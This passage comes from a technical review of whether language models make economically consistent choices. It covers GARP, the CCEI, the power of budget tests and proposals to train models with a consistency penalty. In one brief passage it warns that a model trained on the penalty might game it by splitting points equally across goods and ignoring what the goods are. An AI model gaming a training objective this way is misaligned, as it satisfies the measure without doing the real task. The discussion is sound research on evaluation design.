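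Putting the model's own probability into the prompt changed the fitted costs, although it should not have changed the model's preferences. The models deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost. When the models were told directly which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved toward the requested ones, but some undershot or overshot, and GPT-5's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings at high reasoning and 25 percent at minimal.

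The method depends on models acting on the probabilities they state. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests this on medical diagnoses and finds that stated probabilities often leave out information that affects the choice, though the omissions are small for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues also added random errors to the probabilities, which barely changed their estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) adds support from a different kind of task. Models decided whether to accept contracts that they might fail to complete, and their decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success.

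*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies the payoffs in the task, so they don't have to be inferred from the model's choices. This makes mistakes easier to identify, but it can't show what a model would prefer without instructions. Models can still choose inconsistently when the payoffs are specified. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for errors and as a bet. The payoffs are identical, but the probability weaker models required before acting depended on which version they saw.

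## Can the test be used to grade or train a model?

The experiments so far tested already-trained models. Andrews proposes also using the budget test during development. In the February 2026 version of the proposal, Andrews presented the test only as a way to train models, then added grading in the August version.

The procedure has three steps. A program generates random budgets, the model divides each one between the goods, and the program computes 1 − CCEI from the answers. A developer can report this number as a grade, with 0 the best. In training, the developer can add it as a penalty to whatever the model is already learning to minimize:

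total loss = main loss + λ(1 − CCEI),

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

The test is attractive mainly because nobody has to label anything. Most training signals require someone to supply the right answer or say which of two answers is better, but here a program only compares the model's answers with each other. Budgets are very easy to generate, and a model can answer thousands of them. Andrews would also vary the subject from batch to batch, with groceries in one and a retirement portfolio in another.

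The idea fits within a wider proposal by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) to train models for consistency across outputs. In *Position*, they argue that several familiar failures of language models come from training and judging each output separately. Andrews adds that developers can use theorems like Afriat's to decide which kinds of consistency to ask for.

### Why passing settles the question for the data collected

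If a model's choices satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some well-behaved utility function explains them all. An agent maximizing that function could have made the same choices, so those choices will also pass any other test that every utility maximizer passes. A test for cycles between pairs of options, by contrast, checks only one consequence of maximization, and a model that passes it might fail another test.

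The guarantee covers only the budgets in the batch, and the next budget could produce a contradiction. It also covers only the weakest standard of rationality, which accepts any well-behaved utility function. This standard can accept choices that imply contradictory beliefs. For example, a risk-averse investor divides her points between two assets, A and B, only one of which will pay. With 30 points and prices of 2 for A and 1 for B, she buys 12 units of A and 6 of B. Buying more of the expensive asset makes sense only if she thinks A is at least twice as likely to pay as B. With 300 points and the prices reversed, she buys 60 units of A and 120 of B, which makes sense only if she thinks B is at least twice as likely to pay as A.

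No single belief fits both choices, but they satisfy GARP because the second bundle was far over her budget in the first round. Andrews proposes a separate penalty for choices that no single belief fits, based on a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito, and notes that no one seems to have run such a test on a language model.

### Contradictions that score 1

The CCEI can miss a contradiction if one of the rejected bundles costs exactly the whole budget:

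| Round | Prices of A and B | Bundle taken | Its cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (10, 30) | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (25, 25) | 100 | 60 |

In round 1, the subject could just afford (25, 25) but chose (10, 30), so (10, 30) must be at least as good. In round 2, the subject chose (25, 25) even though (10, 30) would have left 40 points unspent, so (25, 25) must be strictly better. These choices violate GARP. But if e is even slightly below 1, (25, 25) is no longer affordable in round 1 and the violation disappears. The CCEI is therefore 1 and the penalty is 0.

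Such ties are common in experiments with people. Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, reviewed four studies and found that in three of them, most violations were contradictions scoring 1.

Andrews's Lemma 1 shows how to avoid the problem. It makes four assumptions:

- The program draws each round's prices independently, from a continuous distribution.
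- The budget is fixed, or the program draws it independently of the prices.
- The model spends the whole budget.
- Each choice depends only on the prices and budget in its own round.

Under these assumptions, a CCEI of 1 implies, with probability 1, that the choices satisfy GARP. With two goods, the prices at which a bundle chosen in one round would cost exactly the budget form a straight line on a graph of possible prices. Another round's prices had no influence on that bundle, so they are a random point on the graph and have zero probability of landing on the line. The same holds for every pair of rounds, so the probability of any such tie is zero. Without ties, every rejected bundle in a contradictory loop costs strictly less than the budget. If the largest of these costs is a fraction r of the budget, the loop survives at every e between r and 1, so the CCEI is at most r, which is below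 1.

Actual prompts can only approximate this, because they print prices with a limited number of digits. Chen and colleagues rounded returns to two decimals, which makes ties rare but not impossible. More digits would make ties even rarer but would also make the arithmetic harder.

Another solution is to replace the CCEI with a money pump index, which is positive whenever GARP fails. Andrews hesitates because such an index can jump when a choice barely changes. In the table, the loop would let a trader extract 40 of the 200 points spent, so the index is 0.20. If the subject moved along the round 2 budget line to a bundle with slightly less of A and more of B, the new bundle would exceed the round 1 budget. The loop would vanish and the index would drop from 0.20 to 0. The CCEI has no such jump, which makes it easier to use in training.

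### When one choice depends on another budget

A dialogue that shows the model its earlier answers breaks the lemma's last assumption, because from the second round on, the model's choices can depend on earlier prices. If the model always picks the bundle where the new budget line crosses the previous one, as the subject in the table did in round 2, that bundle costs exactly the previous round's budget at the previous round's prices, even when the program draws prices at random. There is no obvious reason for a model to choose this way, but the lemma can no longer rule out such ties. Putting all the budgets in one prompt creates the same problem.

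Asking about each budget in a new conversation would restore the assumption. It would also stop the model from copying a pattern from its earlier answers, which is probably the more serious problem in practice. But Wang and colleagues recommend the multi-turn format.

Two of Andrews's other suggestions also fit badly with the lemma. One is to have a second model design new budgets based on earlier answers, which would make the prices depend on those answers. Andrews acknowledges that the lemma restricts how a program can choose its problems.

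The other is to describe the same problem in several ways and count any contradictions that result. This addresses a weakness, since GPT-3.5's choices changed greatly when Chen and colleagues restated the prices. But rewording the same budget produces exact ties. For example, with returns of 0.80 and 0.20, the program that splits its points in proportion to the numbers it is shown buys (64, 4) under the units-per-point wording and (16, 16) under the points-per-unit wording. Both bundles cost exactly 100 points in either round, so they count as equally good under GARP and the pair adds nothing to the penalty.

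The change in behavior can lower the score only if the resulting choices contradict choices from other budgets. It would be better to give each wording its own random prices and then test all the choices together.

### What a two-good test can't detect

Nearly all the budget experiments on language models used two goods. With two goods, any contradictory loop of choices, however long, includes two choices that contradict each other. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, traces this result to Hugh Rose in 1958 and its GARP version to Banerjee and Murphy in 2006.

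The reason is geometric. If we divide each round's prices by its budget, every chosen bundle costs 1. With two goods, any three rounds include one whose prices are either both no higher or both no lower than some weighted average of the prices in the other two. Suppose the choices form a loop in which x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and x₃ to x₁, and suppose round 1's prices are no higher than such an average. The bundle x₃ costs 1 in round 3 and at most 1 in round 2, so it costs at most 1 at any weighted average of those prices, and therefore at most 1 in round 1. So x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₃, while x₃ is already revealed preferred to x₁. A similar argument covers the other cases.

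With three goods, a model can contradict itself without any two of its choices conflicting. Suppose it has 100 points and always buys only the good with the middle price:

| Round | Prices of A, B and C | Bundle taken | Affordable bundle from another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | 50 of A | 50 of B, for 50 points |
| 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 50 of B | 50 of C, for 50 points |
| 3 | (1, 3, 2) | 50 of C | 50 of A, for 50 points |

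In its choices, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each pair of rounds passes because the third bundle always costs 150 points, but the CCEI for all three rounds is only 0.50. A two-good test therefore gives no separate evidence about whether a model's preferences are consistent over a chain of comparisons.

### More goods or more budgets?

Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that if the number of budgets stays fixed, the share of random choosers who pass GARP approaches 100 percent as the number of goods grows. In their simplest example, with two budgets, the share rises from 82 percent with two goods to about 95 percent with three. Andrews suggests that a GARP penalty may have "more bite" in settings richer than the original experiment's two goods and 25 budgets, but adding goods without adding budgets may not have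 that effect, even though more goods allow new kinds of contradiction.

The proof uses average price ratios between rounds. If A costs twice as much in round 1 as in round 2, and B costs half as much, the two ratios average 1.25 whichever round is compared with the other. Crawford and Tian show that every contradictory loop has at least one step where prices are higher on average in the round whose chooser could supposedly have afforded the other bundle. That bundle can be affordable only if it consists largely of goods that aren't more expensive in that round. With two goods, a random chooser often buys such a bundle. With fifty, random spending is spread thinly over all of them, so the bundle's cost is near the average and over the budget. As long as price differences between goods stay within fixed limits and don't shrink toward zero, the share of random choosers who fail the test falls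 exponentially with the number of goods.

The effect is already large at moderate sizes. In simulations with price variation taken from US grocery purchases, more than 90 percent of random choosers passed a test with 10 budgets and 9 goods. With 50 budgets, 95 percent passed once there were 20 goods. The design that Choi and colleagues used for Dutch households, which resembles the one GPT-3.5 faced, detected random choosers better, but 60 percent would still pass with 25 budgets and 20 goods, compared with about 0.1 percent on Chen and colleagues' two-good budgets.

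Some human experiments choose each budget so that the previous bundle is just affordable. This design made the test even easier to pass. With 10 goods, 97 percent of random choosers passed, compared with 77 percent on ordinary random budgets. The CCEI would also work poorly with this design, because any contradiction between two consecutive rounds would contain a tie and so score a perfect 1.

Andrews's suggestion is therefore half right. More budgets always help, and a language model could answer far more than the simulations' maximum of 50. Seror's moral survey, with 160 rounds, was hard for random choosers to pass even though it had five questions instead of two goods. A test with few goods and many budgets should be demanding, but adding goods without adding budgets will eventually make it almost useless. The theorem is a limit result, so it doesn't imply that going from two goods to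 three always makes a test easier. It also assumes random spending. A model that misread prices and bought only the most expensive of 20 goods would still contradict itself often.

Researchers can also recover some power by requiring more than GARP. In a simulation with 24 goods and 10 budgets, 99.96 percent of random choosers passed GARP. Crawford and Tian then required preferences to be separable, meaning that a chooser's ranking of the goods in one group doesn't depend on the quantities in other groups. With six groups of four goods, at most 7 percent passed. But a rational chooser can fail this stricter test, for example by wanting more butter when they have more bread, if bread and butter are in different groups.

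### Training a forecaster on consistent choices

In *GARP-EFM* (March 2026), Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev used GARP in training without a penalty. They further trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on artificial shoppers whose choices satisfied GARP. Chronos-2 is not a language model, and its task was to predict other people's choices rather than make its own.

Aguiar and Kashaev generated 50,000 shoppers, each with 50 budgets and three goods. For each budget, a program drew a random division of the money, redrawing until the shopper's whole history satisfied GARP. This covers a very wide range of possible tastes without anyone writing down a utility function. They then adjusted a small set of parameters added to the model, between 1 and 2 percent of the total, and left the original ones unchanged.

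The test used the 154 people in the three-asset experiment by Ahn and colleagues. The model saw each person's first 35 choices and all the prices, and predicted up to 15 later choices. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles:

| Choices predicted | Random bundles | Chronos-2 before training | Chronos-2 after training | Reduction from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
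| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The training helped even though most of these people violated GARP. Over 10 choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for the other 33. More consistent people were somewhat easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.456 between CCEI and accuracy.

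It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GARP. Chronos-2 also learned from the artificial data that spending has to add up to the budget, and that someone with a fixed sum gets less of a good when its price rises. It would have learned the same things from choices that obeyed the budget but violated GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model only with the original Chronos-2 and with random bundles, so they can't separate these effects. They could have separated them by training a second copy on unfiltered random choices.

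### Problems with a consistency penalty

Aguiar and Kashaev call Andrews's penalty attractive in theory but raise three objections to the February version. The penalty might affect the training algorithm in unexpected ways, someone has to choose λ, and Nitsch and colleagues found that the CCEI is an unreliable measure of individuals.

The third objection is the weakest, because a developer could average the CCEI over thousands of batches from a single model. Echenique's complaint that the index doesn't measure how often a chooser switches tastes matters more here. A model that went from switching every round to switching once in ten rounds might get no reward for the improvement.

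Choosing λ is difficult because the penalty has no effect if λ is too small, and if it is too large, the model may find the easiest way to satisfy the penalty, such as putting equal points on every good. This could train the model to ignore what the goods are. The main loss would have to prevent that, but it may contain little information about how to divide a budget.

Training on consistent examples needs no penalty, but someone still has to choose the examples. Aguiar and Kashaev regard the two approaches as complementary.

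### Has anyone trained a language model this way?

No one appears to have published a language model trained with a GARP penalty. In the closest cases, researchers train a model toward preferences chosen in advance, whereas Andrews's penalty would not specify which preferences the model should have.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B to show a specified level of risk aversion when choosing between portfolios. For each pair of portfolios, they used the target utility function to calculate what the gap between the model's scores for "A" and "B" should be, then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its actual gap and that target. The model's risk aversion was about 0.009 before training. On new menus after training, it was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045.

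The training also made the model treat identical portfolios more equally, raising that score from 0.836 to about 0.99 for both targets. But with the higher target, the transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958, and the score for keeping the same odds when a worse option is added fell from 0.920 to 0.800. So even training a model directly on a single utility function may not make it more consistent in every respect.

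*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a similar approach for economic games, where untrained models cooperated too much and responded little to payoffs. It argues that prompt instructions are an unreliable fix because the model has to interpret and apply them correctly every time.

Training for consistent probabilities is further along. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, who reduced one kind of inconsistency in models' predictions by penalizing it directly. In a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, models trained to forecast real events also became more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. Accurate forecasts have to be roughly consistent because they all describe the same world. Budget choices have no such external standard, so training on something else is less likely to make them consistent.

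Grading a model with the test requires no new training method. Developers usually train chatbots on human comparisons by fitting a single score to each answer, which assumes that people's preferences contain no cycles. Some newer methods drop this assumption, and the models they produce are obvious ones to test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that no one has run GARP checks on these models, and recommends using such tests to diagnose trained models, not to show that they have stable utility functions.

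A perfect grade doesn't show that a model's preferences are good. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and utility function "could be terrible". A financial assistant that put every client's savings into the riskiest asset, whatever the client needed, would have a CCEI of 1, so training on the penalty alone would not discourage this behavior.
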